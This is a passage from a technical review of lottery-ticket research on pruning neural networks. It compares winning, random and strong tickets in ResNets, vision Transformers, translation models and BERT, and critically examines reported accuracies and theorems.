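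Even after 160 epochs at the low learning rate, the ticket beat the reinitialized subnetwork by 4.5 points. Undertraining can therefore explain why the ticket seemed to match the full network, but not why its original weights were better than new ones.

Ma and colleagues proposed a stricter definition with five conditions:

1. The sparsity is nontrivial and training is long enough.
2. The subnetwork clearly beats a smaller ordinary network with the same number of weights.
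3. At some learning rate, the ticket clearly beats the same mask with new weights, whatever rate the latter uses.
4. At some learning rate, the ticket matches the full network trained at the same rate.
5. At some learning rate, the ticket matches the full network trained as well as possible.

A "clear" advantage means more than half a point. A ticket counts as matching if it falls short by at most 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and 1.5 points on ImageNet. A subnetwork that meets all five conditions is a jackpot ticket, and one that meets only the first four is a secondary prize ticket.

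None of the tested networks produced a clear jackpot ticket. MobileNet-v1, a compact image network, came close on CIFAR-10 at 83% sparsity, as did ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Secondary prize tickets were common on the two CIFAR datasets, but neither ResNet-18 nor ResNet-50 had a clear one on Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet. VGG-16 failed for the opposite reason to ResNet-20. Its subnetworks matched the full network on CIFAR-10 even with new random weights, which left no room for the original weights to do better.

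These conditions apply to weights reset to step 0. Ma and colleagues treat rewinding to a later step as a separate question because it requires partly training the full network first, but they confirm that rewinding to about 5% of the way through training consistently raised accuracy.

### Why the learning rate matters

In 2018, Zhuang Liu's group had guessed that a low learning rate keeps trained weights close to their initial values. To check this, Ma and colleagues took the weights that a mask kept and counted how many of the largest 10% at initialization were also among the largest 10% after the full network had trained. If initial size had no influence on final size, the overlap would be about 10%. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the overlap was higher than that at low learning rates. At high rates it was close to 10%, so a high rate erases most of what the initial weights could have contributed.

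This might suggest that tickets are an artifact of poor training. Another of the group's experiments complicates that view. At 91.4% sparsity, they varied the learning rates used to find the mask and to train the subnetwork:

| Rate used to find the mask | Full network at that rate | Best subnetwork from initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.3% | 89.7% |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 87.4% |

The full ResNet-20 does better at the high learning rate, but the sparse one does 2.3 points better at the low rate. ResNet-20 also yields a secondary prize ticket at this sparsity, so its original weights beat new ones at every rate tested. In the 2018 experiments on ResNet-50, a reinitialized network trained at the high rate beat the ticket trained at the low rate at 80% sparsity. The low rate therefore hurts some sparse networks but is the best available choice for others. ResNet-20 is very small and may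 be more fragile when sparse.

### Residual connections

Ma and colleagues removed every shortcut connection from ResNet-32 to see how architecture affects the search. Their comparison is the most direct evidence about architecture from convolutional networks, because the two versions differ only in their shortcuts and train on the same data.

With the shortcuts, iterative pruning worked better than one-shot pruning, and subnetworks did better at a low learning rate. Without them, iterative pruning lost its advantage and a higher learning rate worked better. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that shortcuts make the error landscape smoother, so small steps can lead to a good solution. On the rougher landscape of the network without shortcuts, small steps may get stuck, and a good solution is hard to reach with either pruning method. Their plots of the landscape around the training paths, at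 94.5% sparsity, fit this explanation, but they show only two of its many dimensions.

Removing the shortcuts also makes a deep network harder to train, as He and colleagues showed when they introduced ResNets, so the experiment doesn't show whether tickets depend on the shortcuts themselves or on anything that makes training easier. And because it compares ways of searching for tickets, it doesn't show that winning tickets exist only in networks with shortcuts.

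The wider set of networks gives little support for such a rule. The two that came close to a jackpot ticket were ResNet-18, which has shortcuts, and MobileNet-v1, which doesn't. VGG-16 has no shortcuts either, but it has 55 times as many weights as ResNet-20, and the group trained it with 75 epochs of warmup and the other CIFAR networks with none. Warmup had helped Frankle and Carbin find tickets, so this difference in training is serious.

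The pattern also reversed on the larger datasets Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. One-shot pruning beat iterative pruning in every ResNet tested, and low learning rates no longer helped, even though the networks still had shortcut connections. Ma and colleagues suggest that these networks are small for such rich data, which makes the loss landscape rough again. They call this explanation intuitive but did not test it. Their results suggest that iterative pruning alone would not have produced winning tickets in Gale's ResNet-50 experiments, which agrees with the March 2019 experiments by Frankle's group.

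A network's size relative to its task may matter more than whether it has shortcut connections. Ma and colleagues suspect that winning tickets are easiest to find in networks of intermediate size, because very small networks need the weights that pruning would remove and very large ones do well with any starting weights.

### Random masks in wide and deep networks

If large networks don't need most of their weights, random masks should improve as networks grow. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this on a wide range of image networks in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*. (Shiwei Liu led this study, and Zhuang Liu led the 2018 study.) They removed random weights before training, kept the mask fixed, and compared the result with the full network.

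They set the layer densities in several ways. The simplest gives every layer the same density. Another, called ERK, gives small layers a higher density than large ones. For a convolutional layer with n_in input channels, n_out output channels and a filter of width w and height h, the density is proportional to

(n_in + n_out + w + h) / (n_in × n_out × w × h).

With 3 × 3 filters, a layer with 16 input and 16 output channels keeps about 4.5 times as large a share of its weights as a layer with 64 of each. A third option is to take the densities from SNIP. The researchers ran SNIP on the untrained network, counted the weights it left in each layer, and replaced its mask with a random one that had the same counts. This uses some training data but doesn't require training the network.

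| Network and dataset | Sparsity | Full network | Random mask, ERK densities | Random mask, SNIP densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 92.37% | 91.57% | 91.86% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.14% | 93.21% | 93.27% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 93.34% | 93.46% | 93.27% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% | 78.11% | 76.28% | 77.55% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70% | 78.11% | 74.50% | 76.81% |
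| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 85% | 78.11% | 68.93% | 73.48% |

On CIFAR-10, random masks in ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 could hardly match the full network even at 10% or 20% sparsity. In ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, they matched it at 60% to 70% sparsity. Adding channels to ResNet-20 had the same effect as adding layers. The choice of layer densities also mattered less in the largest CIFAR networks, where even equal densities did about as well as the others.

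ImageNet was harder. Random masks didn't match the dense network's accuracy in ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 at any of the three sparsities tested, the lowest of which was 30%. They matched it in ResNet-101 and in Wide ResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with more channels, at sparsities between 30% and 50%. The choice of layer densities made a large difference on ImageNet, with SNIP's densities giving accuracy 4.5 points higher than ERK's at 85% sparsity.

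According to the abstract, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 can outperform the full one. That can be true only at mild sparsity, since the pruned network does worse in the table from 60% sparsity onwards. The sparse ImageNet networks also trained for 100 epochs, compared with 90 for the full ones, which could explain a small lead.

Liu and colleagues explain the effect of network size by gradient flow. They argue that a large network still has more weights than it needs after random pruning, so the error signal stays strong enough to train it. Early in training, gradient size in sparse ResNet-20s differed noticeably from that in the full network, and accuracy also differed. Both gaps vanished in ResNet-56 and ResNet-110. In Wide ResNet-50, both shrank as sparsity fell from 85% to 60%. This evidence is a correlation across a handful of networks. Gradient size at the very start of training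 was a poor predictor of accuracy, because the full Wide ResNet-50 had smaller gradients than its sparse versions with SNIP densities and was still more accurate.

The study compares random masks with full networks and includes no rewound tickets. It shows that a random mask can easily match the full network when the network is large and the sparsity is moderate, but a learned mask could still match it at sparsities where a random one fails. Rewinding experiments by Frankle and colleagues show that this happens in the ordinary ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity.

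### How wide a random network has to be

Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022), in *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, gave a mathematical reason why width helps. They asked how wide a randomly masked network must be to contain a given target network, which is smaller and solves the task.

Suppose that the target needs a connection from neuron A to neuron B. A random mask with density p keeps any particular connection with probability p, so it may well have removed this one. But if the wide network has q copies of neuron A, the mask cuts B off from all of them only with probability (1 − p)^q. One surviving connection is enough, because the others can take the value zero. For a target with one hidden layer and m connections from that layer to the output, it is sufficient to have

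q ≥ log(2m/δ) / log(1/(1 − p))

copies of each hidden neuron, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. The first layer has to satisfy a similar condition, and the construction also needs one extra layer to make copies of the inputs. Deeper targets require the same kind of copying at every layer.

Since 1 − p is the sparsity, the required width grows in proportion to 1/log(1/sparsity). Gadhikar and colleagues illustrate this with a target that has 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and a 0.1% chance of failure. The formula then gives these numbers of copies per hidden neuron:

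| Sparsity | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22 |
| 90% | 141 |
| 95% | 288 |
| 99% | 1,469 |

At high sparsity, the required width is roughly proportional to 1/p, so halving the density p doubles the width. The group also proved that no construction can avoid this factor in general, because some single-neuron targets require it.

The theorem makes the success of random masks less mysterious, but it is far from explaining the experiments. At 90% sparsity, the random network in the example keeps about 14 times as many output connections as the target has in total, so most of them do nothing useful. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that SGD will find them.

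Gadhikar and colleagues conclude that a random mask is a good starting point for pruning but a poor final mask. In their tests of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, random masks at 90% sparsity reached between 90% and 93.2% accuracy, depending on the layer densities. At 99% sparsity, accuracy was 82.7% with equal densities and 90.4% with densities that fall with depth. At 99.9%, the best choice of densities, which left the same number of weights in every layer, reached only 68.7%. Letting the connections move during training helped at these high sparsities, raising the accuracy of ERK masks at 99.9% sparsity from 59.2% to 74.1%.

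They then ran IMP inside a random mask. Starting from a full ResNet-18, IMP reached 93.38% on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity and 91.39% at 99%. Starting from a network with 70% of its weights already removed at random, it reached 93.65% and 92.23% with the best layer densities, which decreased with depth. They could therefore remove the first 70% of the weights at random without losing accuracy, and choosing carefully began to matter only in later cuts. Searches for strong tickets also worked inside random masks. At 90% sparsity, they found subnetworks of an untrained ResNet-18 with about 88% accuracy, whether the search began from the full network or from one with 30% of its weights.

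### Concrete Ticket Search

The strength of random masks at initialization could mean that no better masks exist there, or that SNIP, GraSP and magnitude pruning are bad at finding them. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, argue for the second explanation. SNIP and GraSP score each weight as if all the others will stay in place, which is badly wrong when they remove 98% of the weights. Arora and Teuscher found that at high sparsity these methods were often worse than IMP even at optimizing their own objectives.

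Their alternative, Concrete Ticket Search, looks for a good combination of weights:

1. Train the full network briefly, for 7.5 of 160 epochs in the case of ResNet-20, and then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability α of staying in the network. At the start, all these probabilities equal the desired density.
3. For each batch of images, draw a soft mask whose values lie between 0 and 1, and adjust the probabilities by gradient descent so that the masked network works better.
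4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train them from their frozen values.

The soft mask makes the third step possible, because a mask of zeros and ones changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. The method replaces each entry with s = σ((logit(α) + ε)/τ), where σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, logit is its inverse, ε is random noise and τ is a constant set to 2/3. Most values of s fall near 0 or 1, but they change smoothly with α. Each s follows a Concrete distribution, which gives the method its name.

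The best version of the search minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence rather than the classification error. This divergence measures how far the sparse network's predicted probabilities are from those of the full network. The idea is that a subnetwork that behaves like the full network early on will also train like it. A second term pushes the expected number of weights towards the target, and the method rescales this term at every step so that neither term dominates.

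Arora and Teuscher compared their method with IMP with rewinding:

| Network and sparsity | Measure | Concrete Ticket Search | IMP with rewinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 98.2% | top-1 accuracy | 81.7% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-20, 99.3% | top-1 accuracy | 74.0% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-20, 99.7% | top-1 accuracy | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50, 90% | top-1 accuracy | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, 99% | top-3 accuracy | 65.4% | 60.5% |
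| ResNet-50, 99.9% | top-5 accuracy | 24.2% | 6.7% |

Top-3 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's three best guesses. The full networks reached top-1 accuracies of 92.12% on CIFAR-10 and 74.77% on ImageNet, so none of these subnetworks is a winning ticket. The new method beats IMP only at sparsities so high that both methods have lost much of their accuracy. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that it can't equal IMP at the lower sparsities where IMP matches the full network.

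The ResNet-50 comparison is also uneven. To save computation, they had IMP remove 53.58% of the remaining weights in each round instead of 20%, and ran their own search for half its usual number of epochs. With 20% cuts and a late rewinding point, Paul and colleagues had removed about 90% of ResNet-50's weights without loss, so the 71.3% in the table probably understates what IMP can do.

Arora and Teuscher plot a curve for random masks but don't give scores. Their repeat of the shuffling test is more informative. When they shuffled the masks from their own method, Concrete Ticket Search, within each layer, accuracy fell clearly in both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, most of all at high sparsity. The method's layer densities were similar to those of IMP and of SynFlow, another method that prunes before training. But at 98.56% sparsity on ResNet-20, SynFlow reached 70.18% accuracy and Concrete Ticket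 Search reached 80.26%. The ten-point difference must come mostly from which weights the methods keep and from the brief training before the search.

One variant separates these two factors because it searches the untrained network. Its subnetworks did better than versions with shuffled masks and versions with new starting weights. The masks that Su and colleagues tested in 2020 were no better than random ones, but masks that depend on the particular initial weights do exist, at least in two small image networks. The subnetworks fall short of the full network's accuracy, so they support a weaker claim than the original hypothesis. Arora and Teuscher note that nobody has tried the method on networks with attention.

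### The argument over practical value

The original appeal of lottery tickets was that a small network might replace a large one from the start of training. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that this hasn't happened. Finding a ticket still requires training the full network, the search is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and it is unclear how much time current hardware can save by skipping scattered individual weights. They quote Frankle as saying in 2023, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets". He added that there was still much to learn from the original paper about how to do science.

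Jeffares and van der Schaar do see some value in the subject, but think researchers should use it to test broader theories of how networks learn rather than treat it as an isolated puzzle. In their view, it has already influenced methods for pruning during and after training. They also credit the idea that a small share of the weights accounts for most of a network's performance with helping methods that store weights at lower precision or fine-tune only a few of them.

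They also overstate the evidence when they write that it "strongly indicates" that the hypothesis holds broadly. The theoretical study they cite for this is about strong tickets, which need no training. They cite Ma and colleagues on the method's sensitivity to settings, and that study found no clear case of a ticket that starts from initial weights and matches a well-trained network.

The newest results mostly support their pessimism about computation. At 98.56% sparsity in ResNet-20, IMP with rewinding took 3,058 epochs and Concrete Ticket Search took 320, for nearly the same accuracy. But training the full network once takes 160 epochs and gives a far more accurate result. A faster version of the search takes 180 epochs and loses about another point of accuracy. These counts assume that an epoch of sparse training takes as much computation as an ordinary one, which was true of the software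 Arora and Teuscher used. Hardware that benefits from scattered zeros would make the comparison more favorable to sparse training.

Random masks require no search, but they need a larger network to begin with. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a randomly pruned Wide ResNet-50 beat an unpruned ResNet-50 with the same number of weights by two points. It needed twice as many arithmetic operations, because each weight in a convolutional layer is applied at many positions in the image and the pruned network kept more of its weights in layers where each weight is used most often.

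## 2021 to 2026: Vision Transformers, language models trained from scratch, and proofs about attention

Nearly all the experiments on random masks used convolutional networks, so they can't show whether attention makes winning tickets harder to find. Vision Transformers are easier to compare with ResNets than translation models are, because both learn the same image tasks. A vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a token, and processes the tokens with attention and feed-forward layers. In 2022, Xuan Shen and co-authors looked for winning tickets among the weights of one such network and found none at useful sparsities, even with rewinding. But that network also loses accuracy under ordinary pruning, so attention may not be the cause.

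### Weight tickets in DeiT-Small

*Data Level Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Vision Transformers* tested DeiT-Small, which has 22 million weights and reaches 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Shen and co-authors trained the network in full, pruned its attention and feed-forward layers to get a mask, and retrained the masked network from either its original initial weights or rewound weights. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new starting weights. They did not test random masks.

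| Sparsity | Original initial weights | Rewound weights | Same mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% (attention layers only) | 79.6% | n/a | 79.5% |
| 44% | 77.2% | 78.1% | 77.3%, 77.6% |
| 53% | 76.5% | 78.6% | 76.6%, 76.8% |
| 71% | 72.6% | 74.9% | 72.7%, 72.5% |

The last column has two scores where the paper lists the control separately for the rewinding experiments. Without rewinding, the original weights were never more than 0.1 points better than new ones. At 12% sparsity, both the ticket and the control nearly matched the full network.

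Rewinding helped at 71% sparsity, where it beat new weights by 2.4 points, but the network was still five points short of full accuracy. The rewound score at 53% sparsity looks like a misprint. It is higher than the score at 44%, and the paper gives its difference from the control as −0.2 points, although the printed accuracies differ by 1.8. A score of 76.6% would fit both the stated difference and the downward trend, and would mean that rewinding did not help at 53% sparsity.

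Without rewinding, ResNet-50's original weights also did barely better than new ones on ImageNet. The two architectures differ more clearly after rewinding, which restored ResNet-50 to full accuracy at 70% sparsity. The comparison is imprecise because Xuan Shen's paper doesn't give the rewinding point, and rewinding to a later point might have worked better.

For comparison, Xuan Shen's group also tested ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. At 83% sparsity, the ticket reached 90.1% accuracy and the reinitialized network 87.9%, against 90.3% for the full network. These results greatly overstate how well tickets work in ResNets. The full network's accuracy matches what Ma's group got at a learning rate of 0.01, so Xuan Shen's group probably used a low rate, at which the original weights help most. CIFAR-10 is also much easier than ImageNet.

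The group attributes the missing tickets to attention's dependence on its input, but no experiment in the paper isolates this as the cause. A convolution applies the same filters to every image, while attention computes new attention weights for each one, so the group argues that a single mask can't suit them all. But pruning acts on the learned weight matrices, which are also the same for every image. Attention in translation Transformers depends on its input in the same way, yet their rewound tickets performed about as well as gradual pruning until sparsity became very high.

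The rest of the paper redefines a ticket as a subset of image patches. A trained DeiT-Small selects the patches that receive the most attention, and a new network trains on those alone. With 27% of the patches removed, DeiT-Small stays within half a point of its accuracy on all patches and does better than with randomly chosen patches. This is useful evidence that images contain redundant patches, but the network keeps all its weights.

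### A network that is hard to prune

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Chasing Sparsity in Vision Transformers*, compared several other ways of making DeiT networks sparse. Their own method, a form of dynamic sparse training, starts from a random mask at the target sparsity and changes it as the network learns. In DeiT-Small, it removes some of the smallest weights every 15,000 steps and adds the same number of new connections where the gradients are largest. The new connections start at zero, and the mask stops changing after 80% of training.

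Gadhikar and colleagues supplied a baseline with a fixed random mask in their 2025 work on signs. Together with the ticket experiments, these studies give a rough ranking of methods for DeiT-Small:

| Method | Sparsity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 79.9% |
| Dynamic sparse training | 50% | 79.7% |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 50% | 76.9% |
| Learned mask, new weights | 53% | 76.6% |
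| Learned mask, original weights | 53% | 76.5% |
| One-shot magnitude pruning | 50% | 76.3% |
| Smaller network with fewer layers | 0% (11.4 million weights) | 73.9% |
| Random mask | 50% | 69.3% |

The training settings differ, so small gaps mean little. Chen's group trained for 600 epochs, for example, and Gadhikar's for 300.

The ticket does about as well as ordinary pruning, although it doesn't keep its trained weights. It would nearly meet the standard Gale's group used in 2019, which was to match a network pruned during training. The ticket and the pruned network are both about three points less accurate than the full network. In Gale's ResNet-50, gradual pruning to 50% sparsity lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. DeiT-Small seems to have fewer unneeded weights on ImageNet, which would make it hard for any ticket to reach full accuracy.

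A larger vision Transformer loses less accuracy when pruned. DeiT-Base has 87 million weights, and Chen and colleagues found that gradually pruning it to 50% sparsity lowered its accuracy from 81.8% to 80.8%. This fits the suspicion of Ma's group that a network's size relative to its task affects the search for tickets. Testing weight tickets on DeiT-Base would therefore be more informative, but Xuan Shen's group tested them only on DeiT-Small.

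With dynamic sparse training, DeiT-Small can reach nearly full accuracy using half its weights. This doesn't show that the final subnetwork is a winning ticket, because the network wasn't trained with the final mask from the start. Connections that were added and then removed during training may have been essential.

The random mask did worst, about seven points below the learned mask with new weights. This suggests that which weights are kept matters in DeiT-Small, even though their starting values don't. Neither group ran both experiments, so differences in training could explain part of the gap, but the random mask also did worse than an ordinary network of about the same size. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Gadhikar and colleagues got 73.9% on ImageNet with a random mask that kept a fifth of the weights.

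In both architectures, randomly masked networks have trouble learning the right signs for their weights. Gadhikar's group replaced each weight with the product of two adjustable numbers and periodically rebalanced them, which makes it easier for the weight to change sign. This raised the accuracy of the randomly masked DeiT-Small from 69.3% to 70.6%, and that of a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity from 71.6% to 72.2%. Both remained well below networks that had some dense training.

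### Language models trained from scratch

No published study appears to have used IMP, rewinding and a random-mask control to test a decoder language model (the type that predicts the next token in a text) trained from scratch. In 2019, Yu and colleagues tested an LSTM language model trained from scratch, and its tickets beat random ones, but the model had no attention.

*Small LLMs* (2026) addresses a different question, whether it is better to compress a large decoder model or train a small one from scratch. Its experiments prune half of a pretrained model and retrain the rest. In one version, the large model was trained on 200 billion tokens, then whole layers were removed and the pruned model was trained on another 50 billion. The pruned model's loss on web text was 2.54, compared with 2.64 for a model of the same size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. When the model trained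 from scratch was given the full 250 billion tokens, its loss fell to 2.49.

The pruned model's inherited weights therefore helped when retraining was short, but training the small model for the whole budget worked better. Zhuang Liu's group had raised the same issue for image networks with Scratch-E and Scratch-B. These models aren't tickets, because their weights never return to their values from early in training.

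The closest ticket experiment, *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023), used a much smaller Transformer. It trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, in which they memorize the training examples early and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. After a network reached this later stage, the researchers removed its smallest weights in one step and reset the rest to their initial values. The resulting ticket learned to answer new examples with much less delay than the full network, both in the Transformer and in a small fully connected network.

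In Minegishi and colleagues' main set-up, a fully connected network, masks taken before the network had learned to generalize produced tickets that never fully generalized. Masks from SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow at the same sparsity didn't speed up generalization. They conclude that the benefit comes from which connections the mask keeps, not from sparsity itself. This is good evidence that a mask can carry information about a task with a simple, regular solution. But natural language has far less regular structure, and the experiment measured how soon the network generalized, not whether a sparse language model can match a full one.

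### Masks over frozen random weights

A strong ticket requires no weight training at all. The search freezes a network's random weights and adjusts only the mask, usually with an algorithm called edge-popup that Ramanujan and co-authors introduced in 2019. Edge-popup works as follows:

1. Give every weight a score.
2. Run the network using only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top half of each layer.
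3. Work out how each score should change to reduce the error, ignoring the hard cutoff between kept and removed weights.
4. Update the scores, leave the weights alone, and repeat.

"Without training" is thus slightly misleading, since the search adjusts as many scores as there are weights and needs the same kind of data as ordinary training. Random masks are also a very weak baseline for the search, because a random mask over random weights is just another untrained network. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) tried such masks in *Double-Scoring* at 90% sparsity on a dataset of ten types of clothing and got 8.9% accuracy, about what guessing would give.

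Sheng Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied edge-popup to translation. (Xuan Shen led the DeiT study.) They generated random weights for one layer and used them in all six layers of the encoder and decoder, with a different mask each time. Sharing the weights saves memory, because a mask needs only one bit per weight, and it did not significantly change BLEU compared with giving each layer its own random weights.

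These are their scores with half the weights kept, which worked best. The first column is WMT 2014 English-German, and the second is IWSLT 2014 German-English, a much smaller dataset:

| Model | WMT 2014 | IWSLT 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained Transformer | 27.51 | 34.66 |
| One random layer, random embeddings | 17.29 | 29.45 |
| One random layer, trained embeddings | 20.35 | 30.95 |
| The same, with twice as many layers | 21.76 | 31.51 |
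| The same, with twice the width | 25.24 | 34.14 |

A masked random network can translate, but at ordinary size it scores ten BLEU below the trained model on WMT, the larger dataset. Shen and colleagues emphasize the wide version, which reaches 92% of the trained model's score on WMT and 98% on IWSLT. The wide version uses pretrained embeddings. On WMT, these came from Transformer Big, so the result compares a masked network as wide as Big with a trained Base model.

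Strong tickets also exist in vision Transformers, though with a similar loss of accuracy. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (Tsayag and Lindenbaum, 2026) replaced edge-popup's hard cutoff with a gate on each weight. Each gate is a learned number plus random noise, limited to between 0 and 1. A penalty on the expected number of open gates makes the network sparser. After the search, a weight stays if its learned number is positive.

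On CIFAR-10, this method reached 76% accuracy with ViT-Base, an early vision Transformer, at 90% sparsity, and 83.1% with ResNet-50 at 91.5% sparsity. Both strong tickets are some nine or ten points behind networks with trained weights, a larger loss than the "minimal" one Tsayag and Lindenbaum describe. They cite 85.1% for a ViT-Base with trained weights and 30% sparsity, and Zhuang Liu's group had trained a full ResNet-50 to 93.5%. These reference scores come from other papers, so the comparison is crude, but it gives no sign that attention is a special obstacle.

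### The theorem on multi-head attention

Researchers had already proved that fully connected and convolutional networks contain strong tickets if they are wide enough. Extending the proof to attention was harder because attention multiplies two transformed versions of the input, the queries and the keys. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) did so for attention layers with several heads.

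The theorem compares a target layer, which may have any suitably bounded weights, with a wider layer of random weights. It makes these assumptions:

- Both layers have H heads and take input vectors of length d. For simplicity, suppose that their outputs also have length d.
- A constant α, at least √d, bounds the size of the inputs, and no weight matrix in the target can make a vector longer.
- The random layer has keys of length n_K and values of length n_V. Its value and output weights are uniform between −1 and 1, and its query and key weights are uniform between −n_K^(1/4) and n_K^(1/4).

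Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, some choice of masks brings the random layer's output within ε of the target's for every token, provided that

n_K ≥ C d log(8Hα³d^(3/2)/ε) and n_V ≥ C d log(2Hαd^(3/2)/ε),

where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

Because of the logarithm, high precision requires little extra width, but the factor d makes the layer wide to begin with. The base Transformer has d = 512 and eight heads with keys of length 64. With ε = 0.01 and the smallest permitted α, the first condition requires keys of length about 14,000 × C. If C were 1, each head would need keys about 220 times as long as those of the head it approximates.

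The obvious proof would approximate the target's query matrix W_Q by masking the random query matrix, then do the same for the keys. This fails because a mask can only keep a random value or set it to zero, so one random matrix can't imitate an arbitrary one. Otsuka and colleagues avoid the problem by noticing that attention never uses the two matrices separately. The score between tokens xᵢ and xⱼ is

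xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ / √d_K,

where d_K is the length of the target's keys. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters, so the two random matrices together have to imitate a single target matrix.

Two matrices offer much more freedom because each entry of their product is a sum of terms, each the product of a random query weight and a random key weight. Masking either weight removes the term, so approximating an entry means choosing a subset of these random terms whose sum is close to the desired value. Twenty terms have more than a million subsets, and the smallest achievable error shrinks exponentially as the number of terms grows.

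Each entry needs its own choice of terms. The standard construction, from earlier proofs about fully connected networks, divides the key coordinates into d blocks and uses the query mask to connect each block to one input coordinate, so the key mask can choose terms for each entry independently. The number of blocks gives the factor d in the required width, and the length of each block gives the logarithm. The unusual range of the query and key weights cancels the division by √n_K in the random layer's scores.

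The value and output matrices also appear only as a product, so the same argument works for them. A small error in the scores passed to the softmax changes each token's attention weight by only a small proportion. The error in the weighted average therefore stays small, and the bound doesn't depend on the length of the text. Otsuka's group also extends the theorem to whole Transformers, but only without normalization layers, and the required width grows with the number of layers.

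The group checked the theorem on a synthetic task, estimating how fast a point moves around a circle. In a single attention head, the error fell roughly as 0.8 × e^(−0.06n), where n is the dimension of the key and value vectors. By that formula, an error of 0.01 requires a dimension of about 73. As the theorem predicts, the error did not grow without limit as input sequences got longer.

A second, more realistic experiment applied edge-popup to three sizes of GPT-2, a decoder language model, using text from Wikipedia. Multiplying the random query and key weights by n_K^(1/4), about 2.8 in these models, gave strong tickets with lower loss. Larger and smaller factors did worse. The proof thus led to a useful way to initialize the weights, even though the theorem leaves out the normalization layers that GPT-2 has.

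### From existence to a search that works

The theorem guarantees that good masks exist in a wide enough layer, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find them. In the synthetic experiments, Otsuka and colleagues built the masks from the target's weights by working out which random terms add up to each known entry. This method requires already having the target network. Edge-popup doesn't need a target, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find a good mask.

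Christopherson and colleagues regard the search as the main difficulty with strong tickets. Edge-popup requires choosing in advance what share of each layer's weights to keep, and in their small fully connected network its accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% depending on that choice. Their alternative adds a dummy score for every real one and keeps the top half of the combined list. Since the dummies correspond to no weights, each layer can keep any share of its real weights. At 90% sparsity this reached 78.0% accuracy, barely above the 77.7% of edge-popup with equal densities, so its main advantage is avoiding layer-by-layer tuning. They prove that the method can represent every possible mask, but not that the search will find the best one.

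The theorem also doesn't imply that a strong ticket would train better than a random subnetwork, because it concerns weights that never change. In the *Double-Scoring* experiments, which give some evidence on this, Christopherson's group trained the weights kept by masks aimed at 90% sparsity, starting from their original random values. The strong ticket's accuracy rose only from 82.5% to 83.4%. Masks from SNIP and GraSP started near chance and also ended above 83%, with roughly half as many weights as the strong ticket. A mask from movement pruning, which chooses connections while the weights are training, did best at 84.4%. In this network, masks that were accurate before training had no advantage afterwards. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a large Transformer.

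## 2020 to 2026: Random and winning subnetworks in pretrained Transformers

Developers of language systems usually start with a Transformer already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, training it a little further on examples of one task. In 2020, two groups looked for winning tickets in one such model, BERT. Both found that when pruning removes individual weights, a learned mask does far better than a random one. From 2024 onwards, other groups reported that random subnetworks of pretrained models do about as well as the full model, even with 1% of the weights or fewer. These results are compatible because the later groups used masks to choose which weights to train and kept all the others in use.

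### Pretraining as a rewinding point

Sparse ResNets reached full accuracy only from weights that already had some training, and this early training could use a different task that needed no labels. BERT's pretraining also needs no labels, because it uses masked language modelling, in which the network learns to predict hidden words in a text. If early training prepares weights for use in a sparse subnetwork, a million steps of pretraining should be more than enough.

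In their 2020 study of BERT, Chen and colleagues treat the pretrained weights as the initialization, θ₀. They count a subnetwork as a winning ticket if it starts from θ₀ and matches the full BERT after fine-tuning. This definition is practical because anyone can download the pretrained weights, but it drops the idea that a winning ticket comes from a lucky random draw.

A rewound ResNet-50 subnetwork did nearly all of the training itself, whereas in the BERT study the full network does most of it. For MNLI, one of the larger tasks in that study, the full network trains for a million steps and the subnetwork for about 37,000. A BERT ticket is therefore evidence about how much of a pretrained network one can remove before fine-tuning, but it is little evidence about whether a sparse Transformer could learn language by itself.

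### Winning tickets in BERT

Chen and colleagues searched for winning tickets in BERT-Base, a 12-layer encoder with 110 million weights, on ten language tasks and on masked language modelling. They used iterative magnitude pruning. Each round removed 10% of the remaining weights across the whole network and reset the rest to their pretrained values, so removing 70% of the weights took about 12 rounds.

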